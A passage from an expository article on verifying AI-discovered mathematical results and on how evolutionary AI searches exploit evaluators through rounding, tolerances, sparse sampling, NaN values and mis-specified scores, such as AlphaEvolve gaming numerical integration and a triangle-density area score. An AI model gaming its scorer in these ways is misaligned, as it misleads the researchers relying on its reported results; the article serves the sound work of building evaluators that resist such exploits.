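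Some calculations involve numbers that no fraction can represent. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns ω, the exponent in the roughly n^ω operations needed to multiply large n × n matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved an optimisation program that ran for about five hours per candidate and produced an upper bound on ω in floating-point arithmetic. A separate step then rounded the solution to fractions and recomputed everything exactly. This step replaced each logarithm in the constraints with a fraction, chosen so that if the constraints held for the fractions, they also held for the true logarithms.

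### From a near miss to a proof

The search for kissing arrangements can't be exact, because rounding usually leaves a tiny overlap. Georgiev and colleagues placed the centers of the unit spheres at distance 2 from the origin, so two spheres overlap by 2 − d when the distance d between their centers is less than 2. Once the total overlap is below about 10^−20, a short lemma in the white paper makes it possible to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

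Let C be a finite set of points, none of them the origin. Suppose that the smallest distance between two points of C is at least as large as the greatest distance of any point from the origin. Then moving each point x along its own direction to distance 2 from the origin gives the centers of a valid kissing arrangement. To prove this, take two points x and y, and write ⟨x, y⟩ for their inner product. The assumption gives

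‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩ = ‖x − y‖² ≥ max(‖x‖², ‖y‖²)

and therefore

2⟨x, y⟩ ≤ min(‖x‖², ‖y‖²) ≤ ‖x‖ ‖y‖

The cosine of the angle between x and y is thus at most 1/2, so the angle is at least 60 degrees. Two points at distance 2 from the origin with at least 60 degrees between them are at least 2 apart, so the unit spheres centered on them don't overlap.

AlphaEvolve's 593 points have integer coordinates, so their squared lengths and the squared distances between them are also integers. The final check compares the 593 squared lengths with the 175,528 squared distances. The lemma allows the points to lie at slightly different distances from the origin, so their coordinates can be rounded to integers.

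Rounding succeeds if the arrangement has some slack. Suppose every pair of centers is at least 2 + s apart, and we multiply all coordinates by a large number K and round them to integers. In 11 dimensions, rounding moves a point by at most √11/2, or about 1.66, so the distance between two points shrinks by at most 3.32 and a point's distance from the origin grows by at most 1.66. The lemma still applies if K is about 5/s or more. If some spheres touch exactly, s is zero and no K is large enough.

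The next record in 11 dimensions needed a more precise check. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and build on one another's attempts. On 8 April 2026 an agent submitted a promising arrangement whose spheres overlapped slightly. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic was too imprecise to check it, so the company had to improve the verifier overnight. In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 2 are about 2 × 10^−16 apart, so code that computes d first can't detect a smaller overlap.

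Other agents then reduced the total overlap from 10^−13 to 10^−50, but the spheres still overlapped. The agents finished the construction by replacing values such as 1.9999… with 2, and by 11 April they had a valid arrangement of 604 spheres. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, give 604 as the best known lower bound in a table they have since updated.

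Exact checks remain practical for much larger arrangements. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) includes a brute-force program, separate from the search code, that tests every pair of points. A pair passes if ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 0 or 4⟨x, y⟩² ≤ ‖x‖²‖y‖², which is the 60-degree condition written without square roots. In 39 dimensions, the program tested 296 billion pairs and found no violation. Some coordinates in 38 dimensions are around 10^17. The product of two such numbers is too large for a standard 64-bit integer, and in some programming languages the result would be wrong without any warning, so the program uses 128-bit integers for those products.

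A spherical t-design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues used an error measure that is never negative and equals zero only for a true design. They stopped at an error below 10^−8, without proving that exact designs exist. On the ordinary sphere, AlphaEvolve found sets of 198, 200, 202 and 204 points for t = 19, and of 234 and 236 points for t = 21. These would improve on the published results if exact designs of those sizes exist.

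A kissing arrangement only has to satisfy inequalities, which can have enough slack to absorb rounding errors, but a spherical design has to satisfy equations, which have no slack. A small error also doesn't guarantee that an exact solution exists nearby. For example, x = 0 satisfies x² + 10^−9 = 0 with an error of 10^−9, but the equation has no real solution. The equation x² − 2 = 0 does have a solution between 1.414 and 1.415, which exact arithmetic can prove by showing that 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more than 2. Certifying a design would take a similar argument with hundreds of unknowns. Georgiev and colleagues suggest a fixed-point method, together with software that tracks error limits through every calculation.

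### Counting safe cells for the moving sofa

For some geometric problems, an evaluator can use a one-sided bound instead of an exact value. The three-dimensional moving sofa problem asks for the largest connected solid that can travel through a corridor with two turns, one in a horizontal plane and one in a vertical plane. AlphaEvolve proposed a route as a sequence of shifts and rotations, and the evaluator computed the largest solid that could follow it. In principle, the evaluator starts with a solid that fills the corridor and removes every part that would leave the corridor at any point along the route.

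Standard geometry libraries represent such solids as meshes. Georgiev and colleagues found these libraries too slow and their accumulated errors hard to control mathematically. After thousands of intersections, the calculations often blew up. A search could have exploited these errors, since the evaluator would sometimes have reported a volume that no real solid has.

The group used a cloud of points instead. They smoothed each route so that every step was a very small movement, then determined rigorously which points stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave them a lower bound on the number of small cells that stay entirely inside. For example, no part of a cube with side h is farther than h√3/2 from its center, so the entire cube is safe if its center always stays at least that far from the walls, plus an allowance for movement between steps. The number of safe cubes times h³ is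 then a lower bound on the volume. This bound can be too low because cubes near the surface may fail the test even though they would fit.

This method gave a rigorous lower bound of 1.81 on the volume, 0.03 below the group's own estimate of 1.84. Georgiev and colleagues estimated the volumes of two earlier designs at 1.7391 and 1.7699 by sampling about 3.4 million points, so the claim that the new bound beats those designs still depends on estimates.

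### Claims about infinitely many cases

Georgiev and colleagues wanted Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, for infinitely many primes p. Testing can't cover them all, so they combined three AI systems. AlphaEvolve found a construction that did well on many large primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

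In three dimensions, one construction works for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

The group compared formulas like this one with the actual sizes for several primes. For p = 5, the formula gives 53, which matches a direct count of the points in the set. A match at one prime is weak evidence, because an incorrect formula can match there too. For example, (p³ + 3p² + 3p − 3)/4 also gives 53 for p = 5, but for p = 13 it gives 685, while the correct formula gives 697, the actual number of points. Checking more primes adds confidence, but showing that a formula holds for all primes requires a proof.

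A Lean proof is also a finite object that can be checked exactly. AlphaProof may produce the proof by any method, and Lean's checking program then checks whether each step follows. Trusting the result doesn't require trusting AlphaProof, just as trusting a cap set doesn't require trusting the model that wrote the priority function.

This last stage worked only for a fairly simple proof, whose ingredients Lean's mathematical library already contained. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof turned out to involve elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. The number of solutions to such an equation modulo p varies irregularly from one prime to the next, by an amount that can be as large as about 2√p. As a result, the group had only an approximate formula:

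p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2))

The last term is an error that grows no faster than a constant times p^(3/2). Without a value for that constant, comparing the formula with actual sizes can't confirm it. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves, as they did in five dimensions. Those results rest on careful human reading instead of a computer check, though they may be just as correct.

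Complexity theory has another way to get from a finite object to a general theorem. The MAX-4-CUT problem is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. No known fast method always finds the best division, and researchers want to know how close a fast method can come. Proofs that even a good approximation is hard to find often use a *gadget*, a small network that translates a piece of one hard problem into a piece of another. Replacing the gadget with a better one yields a stronger theorem without changing the rest of the proof, a technique Google Research calls "lifting".

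In 2025, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to find a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some links have up to 1,429 times the weight of others. They used it to prove that approximating MAX-4-CUT within a factor of 0.987 is NP-hard; the previous best result was 0.9883. For a related problem, they also found special graphs with as many as 163 nodes, while earlier computer searches had reached 10.

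Checking such gadgets takes a lot of computation because there are 4^19, or about 275 billion, ways to assign 19 nodes to four groups. AlphaEvolve made the checker 10,000 times faster, partly through branch and bound, which skips a group of cases once a bound shows that none of them can affect the answer. The researchers therefore searched with a checker that a language model had rewritten, without the protection of a fixed evaluator. They restored that protection at the end by running the original brute-force checker on the final gadgets. A bug in the fast checker could have wasted computing time or made the search miss a good gadget, but it couldn't have let a false one into the theorem.

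The computer check covers only the gadget, so the theorem also depends on the surrounding proof being correct. Many kissing number results have the same structure. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), each of nineteen lower bounds depends on a mathematical argument that covers every type of pair and on a finite object that meets the argument's conditions. A program can confirm that the object meets them, but an error in the argument would still invalidate the bound. The brute-force test of all 296 billion pairs in 39 dimensions doesn't use the argument, so such an error wouldn't affect it.

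### What an exact check leaves open

Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors, but not programming mistakes. For example, a cap set checker whose loop skips the last vector would accept FunSearch's 512 vectors with any other vector added at the end, and report a new record of 513. The best protection is a second checker that someone else writes from the definition, which takes little work when the definition is short.

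*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) tested several search methods, including OpenEvolve, on a problem about points with integer coordinates. The goal was to find 11 points in three dimensions, or 21 in four, that cannot be split into two groups whose convex hulls share an integer point. (The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains a group.) A fixed evaluator counts these shared points and accepts a set only if there are none. OpenEvolve's best set in each dimension had one shared point, so the evaluator rejected both. The software that a checker calls can also be wrong.

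Although all the coordinates are integers, part of this test uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that normally works in floating-point arithmetic. If Gurobi missed a valid split, the count would be too low, and one such error would be enough to falsely accept a set with a count of one. Any count of zero would therefore be worth checking again in exact arithmetic. Xu and colleagues also caution that their failure to find a valid set doesn't show that none exists.

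Published data lets other people repeat a check. Cohn and Li proved their kissing bounds without a computer, but they also released the coordinates and checking code in case they had overlooked something. Their paper did contain a mistake. They had written that a certain symmetry group has 1,152 elements, when it has 11,520, and other mathematicians pointed out the missing symmetry. The code couldn't catch this mistake because whether the spheres fit doesn't depend on how their symmetries are described.

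The remaining risk is that people claim something other than what the checker tested, for example by leaving out the conditions on a result. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications are a record for recipes of the form described above, with complex numbers allowed. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. A recipe with 47 was already known for arithmetic modulo 2.

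Whether a result is a record also depends on facts outside the check. Bhan and colleagues found a table with 11 rows, 21 columns and 116 ones, which proves that 116 is possible. They could call it the exact maximum only because other researchers had already proved that no such table has more. If that proof were wrong, the table would still be valid, but it might not be the best. The 593-sphere arrangement is also still correct, although it stopped being the record in April 2026.

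Definitions can contain conditions that are easy to leave out of the code. The moving sofa must be connected, so a program that counts safe cells also has to confirm that they form one piece. Formal proofs have this problem too. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check whether that statement describes a Kakeya set.

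## Numerical errors that a search can exploit

Many evaluators score lengths, areas, integrals or maxima. These are rarely whole numbers or simple fractions, so computers usually calculate them in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. False acceptances can then come from rounding, from a tolerance added to allow for rounding, or from using a finite set of samples to approximate a continuous quantity. Some of these errors are tiny but still larger than the margin between two records, and some that start tiny change the score a hundredfold.

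### Rounding

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can miss an overlap between two circles. If their radii are 0.501 and 0.503 and their centers are 1 apart, the radii add up to 1.004 and the circles overlap by 0.004. The computer rounds the sum to 1.00, which equals the distance between the centers, so it finds no overlap. With 16 digits, the missed overlap is only about 10^−16, which hardly matters unless a later step magnifies it.

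Division by a number close to zero does exactly that. In the touching-cylinders problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for seven infinite cylinders of radius 1. Two of them touch when their axes are 2 apart, so the smooth score adds up (2 − distance)² over all pairs, with zero as the target. If the axes have directions u and v (vectors of length 1), and w leads from a point on one axis to a point on the other, the distance between them is

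|w · (u × v)| / |u × v|

The denominator in the distance formula is the sine of the angle between the cylinders' axes. At an angle of 10^−14, a rounding error of 10^−16 in the numerator shifts the computed distance by 0.01. At an angle of 10^−16, the computed distance can be almost anything, so a search could reach a computed distance of 2 by making the cylinders nearly parallel.

To prevent this, the group required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. If two axes are 3 apart sideways and their directions differ by 10^−14, their closest approach is about 3 × 10^14 away, far outside the cube. The rule would also reject a valid arrangement in which two cylinders touch outside the cube.

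With this restriction, AlphaEvolve brought the total for seven cylinders down to about 10^−23 in two hours. No distance was then off by more than about 3 × 10^−12, which is close enough to attempt a rigorous proof. Other mathematicians had already proved that seven such cylinders exist, after computations that took months. For eight cylinders, the total never fell below 0.003, an error of about 0.01 per pair. Rounding error is far too small to explain that failure. The failure is consistent with a count of the equations, since eight cylinders must satisfy 28 conditions with only 26 adjustable numbers.

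Rounding can also upset a yes-or-no decision. To decide whether points form a convex polygon, a program checks whether the path through each three of them turns left or right. For the points (0, 0), (1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.03), the answer is the sign of

1.01 × 1.03 − 1.02 × 1.02 = 1.0403 − 1.0404 = −0.0001

When rounded to three digits, both products become 1.04, so their difference is zero and the direction of the turn is lost. This is a good reason to reject nearly flat triangles, as Georgiev and colleagues did in their search for sets of points without a convex k-sided polygon. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found a set of 2^(k−2) + 1 points with just one such polygon. For k = 7, the set has 33 points. A set of 33 points with no such polygon would have raised the known lower bound, and an error in the direction of a single turn could have produced that result falsely.

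The largest jumps in score come from problems where the evaluator has to locate something. In the group's uncertainty-principle problem, AlphaEvolve chose a polynomial, and the evaluator estimated where it changes sign for the last time. The closer to zero this happened, the better the score. Suppose that the exact polynomial is

(x − 1)(x² − 200x + 10,000 − 10^−13)

At x = 100 the second factor equals −10^−13, so the last sign change lies just beyond 100. But 64-bit floating-point numbers near 10,000 are about 2 × 10^−12 apart, so the computer rounds the constant to 10,000. The second factor becomes (x − 100)², which is never negative, and the evaluator reports the last sign change at 1, improving the score a hundredfold because of a rounding error of one part in 10^17.

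The danger was real for this problem because many candidates were built from double roots, where a polynomial touches zero without crossing it. The group's slower evaluator used rational arithmetic, which would keep the 10^−13. For a related bound on sphere packing, they needed both extended precision and rational arithmetic to write a usable evaluator. With twelve double roots, AlphaEvolve reached an upper bound of 0.3216 on the constant, which is below an earlier published bound of 0.3283 but above the 0.3102 that other researchers had already announced.

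Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, lists "floating-point edge cases" among the possible causes of artificially high scores. One such case is the special value "not a number" (NaN), which results from calculations like 0/0. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. A packing evaluator that rejects a circle only when a comparison such as x − r < 0 is true would therefore accept 26 circles with NaN centers and radii of a billion, for a score of 26 billion. Requiring x − r ≥ 0 to be true would fix this, as would rejecting NaN values before any other test.

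### Tolerances

A strict test on rounded numbers rejects some valid answers. Circles with radii 0.1 and 0.2 and centers 0.3 apart touch without overlapping. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is about 6 × 10^−17 higher than 0.3, so a strict test reports an overlap. Many evaluators avoid this by ignoring violations up to some tolerance τ.

A search can exploit the evaluator's numerical tolerance. Four circles of radius 0.25 fit in a unit square in a two-by-two grid, and their radii add up to 1. If the evaluator allows overlaps and border crossings of up to 0.01, each radius can grow to 0.255, which raises the score to 1.02 without changing the arrangement.

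The model doesn't have to discover this allowance when the prompt contains it. *SpecEvo* (2026) prints the advice that its evolutionary search system accumulated for packing 21 circles in a rectangle. The first item is to keep centers at least as far apart as the sum of the radii "minus the tolerance". A program that follows this advice treats the tolerance as part of the constraint, so its circles can overlap by up to that amount.

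AlphaEvolve wrote a tolerance into a formula when Georgiev and colleagues gave it a textbook puzzle: how far can a stack of n blocks, each of width 1, reach over the edge of a table? The limit is H_n/2, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For two blocks that is 3/4. The evaluator contained a small constant t to allow for rounding, and AlphaEvolve's program placed block k, counting from 0 at the bottom, at

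(H_n − H_(n−k−1))/2 − 2t

The first term is the textbook solution. The second comes from the evaluator's requirement that the stack's center of mass lie more than t inside the edge of the table. The tolerance is harmless here because the stack reaches slightly less far than the true limit.

The evaluator was more generous higher up. It let the center of mass of the upper blocks stick out by as much as t beyond the block supporting them. Solving its conditions as equations shows that a program using every allowance could come as close as it liked to

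H_n/2 + (H_n − 2)t

This exceeds the true limit once H_n is greater than 2, which happens with four blocks. The excess is tiny and the evolved program did not exploit it, but the same constant t made the evaluator stricter in one test and looser in another.

### Circle-packing records

Circle packing shows how an evaluator's tolerance can raise the score. If every radius in a valid packing of 26 circles grows by τ/2, two circles overlap by at most τ, and no circle crosses the border by more than τ/2. An evaluator with tolerance τ accepts this packing, and the score, which is the sum of the radii, rises by 13τ even though the circles' centers have not moved. With τ = 10^−6, the gain is 1.3 × 10^−5.

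The other half of the allowance at the border is worth a little more. Subtracting τ/2 from every radius of an accepted packing leaves a valid packing of a slightly larger square, with sides of length 1 + τ. If S is the best possible sum under strict rules, the best under the tolerance is therefore

(1 + τ)S + 13τ

With τ = 10^−6, this comes to 1.56 × 10^−5 more than S.

Restoring strict validity is easy. Subtracting τ from every radius removes all overlaps and crossings, and lowers the sum of the radii by 26τ, or 2.6 × 10^−5. Subtracting τ/2 and then shrinking the whole packing by a factor of 1 + τ lowers the sum by only 1.56 × 10^−5. The actual violations are often much smaller than τ, so a smaller reduction is enough.

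Whether these amounts matter depends on how close the records are. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, describe an open system that can also train its language model during the search. They list the following scores for 26 circles:

| New record | Previous record | Margin | Margin divided by 1.3 × 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2.63586276 | 2.634 | 1.9 × 10^−3 | about 140 |
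| ShinkaEvolve, 2.63598283 | 2.63586276 | 1.2 × 10^−4 | about 9 |
| ThetaEvolve, 2.63598308 | 2.63598283 | 2.5 × 10^−7 | about 1/50 |

A tolerance of 10^−6 is too small to have produced either of the first two improvements. It could have produced an improvement fifty times as large as the third, for which even a tolerance of 1.6 × 10^−8 would have been enough.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator for this problem is strict. OpenEvolve's checking script has a tolerance of 10^−6, which later systems adopted. Lange and colleagues used the script for ShinkaEvolve's main run, then tested the result with AlphaEvolve's strict code. Reducing every radius by 10^−8 made the packing valid. This lowers the sum of the radii by 2.6 × 10^−7, which is as much as the margin of the next record, so comparisons at this level depend on whether a score was computed before or after the correction. In a separate run, they used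 the strict code throughout and reached 2.63597771. That is about 5 × 10^−6 below the main run, though two runs of such a search would probably differ anyway.

Wang and colleagues also searched with a tolerance of 10^−6, but they treat the tolerant and strict versions as separate tasks. Their best tolerant score is 2.6359857, and they obtained their strict record by slightly shrinking the radii of packings from the tolerant search. They note that even after a cut of 10^−6 per radius, their packings beat AlphaEvolve's. But a cut of that size would lower their best score to about 2.63596, below ShinkaEvolve's, so their record depends on the smaller correction they used.

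The best strict value on record is 2.635983084917…, which Agarwal (2026) confirmed in exact arithmetic in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*. This value matches ThetaEvolve's strict record to all eight decimals. The best tolerant score is higher by 2.6 × 10^−6, about a sixth of the excess that the tolerance allows.

This value also helps to interpret scores published with fewer digits. The 2.63598 that Assumpção and colleagues report for CodeEvolve agrees with it, but the 2.63599 that Ishibashi and colleagues report for Vesper is too high, because a number that rounds to 2.63599 is at least 2.635985. It seems much more likely that a tolerance contributed the extra 2 × 10^−6 or so than that Vesper found a better packing than any on record. A tolerance of 10^−6 would be enough to explain the difference.

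The search in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* used a strict verifier from the start. The verifier shares no code with the evolved solver, allows no tolerance, adds up the radii itself and shrinks the packing slightly to remove rounding artifacts. For 26 and 32 circles, the search matched the records or came within 10^−6 of them, but beat neither. It also set ten new records, for between 101 and 114 circles. These did not depend on the zero tolerance, since the smallest improvement was 0.125 and a tolerance of 10^−6 could have added only about 6 × 10^−5.

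Records for packing 12 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon are also close together. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) list sides of 3.9419 from AlphaEvolve, 3.9417 from general-purpose optimisation software and 3.9416 from their own system. An overlap tolerance of 5 × 10^−5 could shorten the side by 0.0001, the difference between the last two records. Their evaluator discards any arrangement in which hexagons overlap or cross the border. It rejected the output of a baseline system's best program, which had evolved on 11 hexagons and produced overlaps when they ran it on 12.

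### Samples in place of continuous quantities

Some scores depend on infinitely many points, and an evaluator can calculate only finitely many. One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried concerns polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1. The aim is to make the largest absolute value on the unit circle of the complex plane as small as possible, relative to the square root of the number of coefficients. This ratio can never be less than 1. Take

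p(z) = 1 + z − z² + z³

and an evaluator that samples four points, z = 1, i, −1 and −i. The values are 2, 2, −2 and 2. The square root of the number of coefficients is also 2, so the ratio is 1, a perfect score. But at the point one third of the way around the circle, z³ = 1 and z − z² = i√3. There p(z) = 2 + i√3, whose absolute value is √7, or about 2.65. The true ratio is 1.33.

The maximum over a sample of points can't exceed the true maximum, so sampling is safe when the search tries to raise the maximum. When the search tries to lower it, as here, it can exploit the underestimate. The reverse holds for a minimum, because a sampled minimum can't be below the true one.

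Schmeisser's conjecture is that, if all of a polynomial's roots lie in the unit disk, every point in the convex hull of the roots is within distance 1 of a critical point (a point where the derivative is zero). The group's evaluator checked only selected points of the hull, such as the midpoints between roots. It could have missed a counterexample, but apart from rounding it couldn't have reported a false one, because a single hull point more than distance 1 from every critical point is enough to disprove the conjecture.

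AlphaEvolve exploited errors in numerical integration in a problem where each candidate was a function f. The exact score is the smallest integral of f(x)f(x+t) over x for any t from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the integral of |f|. A block of height 1 and length 2 scores 0.25. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

A simple function shows how samples can fail here. Let f be 1 on three spikes of width 0.01, placed at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose that the evaluator tries only the shifts t = 0, 0.5 and 1:

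```
integral of f = 0.03, and its square = 0.0009
shift 0:      three spikes coincide, overlap 0.03
shift 0.5:    two spikes coincide,   overlap 0.02
shift 1:      one spike coincides,   overlap 0.01
score = 0.01 / 0.0009 = 11.1
```

At t = 0.25 no spikes coincide, so the true score is 0. Making the spikes ten times narrower raises the false score to 111, and there is no upper limit. Integrals computed from samples have the same weakness, because a spike between two sample points adds to the true integral but not to the computed one.

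Georgiev and colleagues attempted this problem first and let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that suited the integration method "in just the right way". The proven limit of 0.411 made the false scores easy to recognise.

The group would now restrict candidates to bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, as it did for similar problems later. If f has the constant value a_i on the i-th step and each step has width h, the overlap at a shift of kh is

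h(a_0 a_k + a_1 a_(k+1) + a_2 a_(k+2) + …)

The overlap is linear between consecutive multiples of h, so its smallest value occurs at a multiple of h, provided 1 is also a multiple of h. A finite number of sums therefore gives the exact score, apart from rounding. The spikes do not improve the score under this evaluator, because it also computes the overlap at shifts where they do not line up.

### What each defence costs and guarantees

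Exact arithmetic gives the strongest guarantee, and for a finished packing it costs almost nothing. Agarwal stored each center and radius with 50 decimals and treated them as exact fractions. The check for overlap between circles i and j is

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² − (r_i + r_j)² ≥ 0

This form avoids the square root in the usual distance formula, so a computer can test it with whole numbers. Including those for the borders, there are 429 inequalities, and all of them hold with no tolerance. Digits beyond the sixteenth make no practical difference to the score, but they make it possible to satisfy every inequality strictly.

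Exact arithmetic is much less practical inside a search. Squaring a fraction doubles the number of digits in its numerator and denominator, so twenty successive squarings turn 10 digits into about 10 million. An evolved program that tries millions of arrangements needs a score that is faster to compute. Fractions also can't exactly represent π, most square roots or most values of trigonometric functions.

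Interval arithmetic can handle those numbers. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outward, so the true value stays between them. For example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, and √3 between 1.73 and 1.74, so their sum lies between 3.14 and 3.16. This proves that the sum is greater than 3.1, but not whether it is less than 3.15. With one more digit, the limits become 3.146 and 3.148, which prove that it is. An evaluator that accepts a candidate only when the whole interval passes the test can't wrongly accept one because of rounding. It will sometimes reject a good candidate because the interval is too wide.

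More digits don't always make the interval narrow enough. If x is known only to lie between 1 and 2, a program that computes x − x by these rules gets an interval from −1 to 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers. People often have to rewrite a formula before interval arithmetic gives a useful answer, which takes mathematical work for each new problem.

Agarwal used interval arithmetic to prove that no packing of 26 circles has a sum of radii above 2.7169. The proof reduces the question to a finite list of inequalities that involve π, square roots and tangents. A program makes 618 checks and accepts each strict inequality only if the entire interval lies on the correct side. The tightest inequality in one group has a slack of about 2.9 × 10^−5, so intervals as narrow as 10^−19 are easily precise enough to verify it.

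A proven limit of this kind is a useful defence in itself, because any strict score above it must come from an error. A weaker limit takes two lines. The circles fit in a square of area 1, so πΣr² ≤ 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(Σr)² ≤ 26 Σr² ≤ 26/π

The sum is therefore at most 2.877. An evaluator that rejects any higher sum would block the packing with a score of 26 billion with one comparison. No such limit can catch a gain of 10^−5 from a tolerance, because even the better limit is 0.081 above the sum for the best packing.

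Restricting the candidates takes little computing time and can remove a whole class of errors, as fixed steps do for the overlap integral, but it may exclude the best solution. Georgiev and colleagues faced this tradeoff when they looked for arrangements of points and lines with as many points as possible lying on the lines. A floating-point test can't reliably distinguish a point on a line from one very close to it, so they allowed only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This makes the test exact but excludes some arrangements that don't fit on an integer grid. For step functions, the loss from the restriction shrinks as the steps get narrower, and one of the group's best functions has 50,000 steps.

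Finer grids after the run, like those the group used for the polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1, are cheap because they apply only to a few finalists. They expose a candidate like the cubic above, but by themselves they only replace one set of samples with a larger one. A guarantee needs a limit on how fast the function can change between samples. For polynomials on the unit circle, Bernstein's inequality provides one: a polynomial of degree n changes at a rate of at most n times its own largest absolute value. Let M be this largest value and m the largest among K evenly spaced samples. No point of the circle is more than an angle of π/K from a sample, so M − m is at most nMπ/K, and therefore

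M ≤ m / (1 − nπ/K)

provided that K is greater than nπ. With degree 100 and 100,000 samples, the true maximum is at most 0.32 percent above the sampled one. With degree 3 and four samples, K is too small and the formula gives no limit at all. The spikes show why a function with unrestricted jumps has no such guarantee on any grid.

An independent second evaluator can also catch faults in the numerical software that the first relies on. In the Kakeya needle problem, the aim is to slide thin triangles or parallelograms over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. Georgiev and colleagues computed the area with a standard geometry library, then checked it without using any of the library's calculations, by testing which points of a random sample or a dense grid the shapes covered.

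Its weakness is precision. If the shapes cover a fifth of a unit square, an estimate from a million random points has a typical error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000,000) = 0.0004

Each additional correct decimal place requires a hundred times as many points. A check like this would reveal that the library had left out a triangle, but couldn't confirm an improvement in the fifth decimal place.

The three-dimensional version used random sampling as the evaluator, so the choice of sample points also mattered during the search. Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds, which make the evaluator use the same points every time, followed by a test of the winners on held-out data. With fixed points, a program gets the same score however often it runs, so rerunning it cannot produce a lucky score. However, shapes that happen to avoid those points score better than they should, just as the cubic scores perfectly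 on four points, and evolution can increase the effect because the points never change. Testing the finalists on a new random sample after the run removes that advantage and requires only one extra evaluation per finalist. It does not correct a rounding error or a generous tolerance, which would affect the new sample in the same way.

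## Scores that are computed correctly but measure the wrong thing

Some exploits involve no miscalculation, because the formula itself rewards something other than the intended goal. Unlike exploits of numerical errors, these would keep their scores even if the evaluator had unlimited precision and unlimited sample points. The narrow spikes and near-parallel cylinders would lose their false scores under those conditions, but the program that gave 97 percent of the experts a weight of zero would keep its score because it did balance its processors.

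### Triangles in graphs

Georgiev and colleagues made this kind of mistake with a problem whose answer they already knew. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs. Its edge density ρ is the share of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples whose three pairs are all joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density of a very large graph for each ρ. Alexander Razborov had proved the exact answer, a curve C(ρ).

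AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 lists of numbers, each describing a large graph. The evaluator calculated both densities for each graph, plotted the 100 results as points, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area was better. To make the task harder, the researchers did not tell the model what the numbers meant, so it had almost no information except the score.

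The search soon reached an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, which should be impossible. All 100 points were achievable. The error was in the lines, which assume that every point between two achievable points is achievable too. Between ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 2/3, the true curve is

C(ρ) = (1 − s)(2 + s)²/18, where s = √(4 − 6ρ)

Between 1/2 and 2/3, the curve rises from 0 to 2/9 but bulges above the straight line joining its ends. Halfway along, the true minimum is 0.119 and the line is at 0.111. The area under the line is 1/54, compared with 1.05/54 under the curve, so a candidate with graphs at both ends and none in between gets an area almost 5 percent too small. The curve has similar bulges between 2/3 and 3/4, between 3/4 and 4/5, and so on. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of these bulges as possible. Requiring more graphs would not have fixed this, because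 the candidate sets their positions.

The repair uses two facts. Removing edges never creates a triangle, so C(ρ) can't fall as ρ rises. Adding an edge to a graph with n points creates at most n − 2 triangles. Raising the density from ρ to ρ′ takes (ρ′ − ρ)n(n − 1)/2 new edges, which create at most (ρ′ − ρ)n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triangles. Since there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, the triangle density rises by at most 3(ρ′ − ρ). For ρ ≤ ρ′, this gives

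C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ)

The new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, then measures the area that lies under all of these lines. Suppose a graph has edge density a and triangle density b. Then b is at least C(a), the minimum triangle density at edge density a. To the left of a, the curve is no higher than C(a), so it never rises above the horizontal line at b. To the right, it never rises above the sloping line b + 3(ρ − a). The curve therefore never rises above any of the lines, so the measured area is never smaller than the true area.

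Leaving a gap now worsens the candidate's score. With graphs only at 1/2 and 2/3, the new boundary halfway between them is at 0.222, nearly twice the true value, and adding a graph in the gap lowers it. If 100 graphs lie on the true curve, evenly spaced between densities 1/2 and 1, the measured area exceeds the true area of about 0.21 by at most about 0.005. With this score, the search converged to the correct curve.

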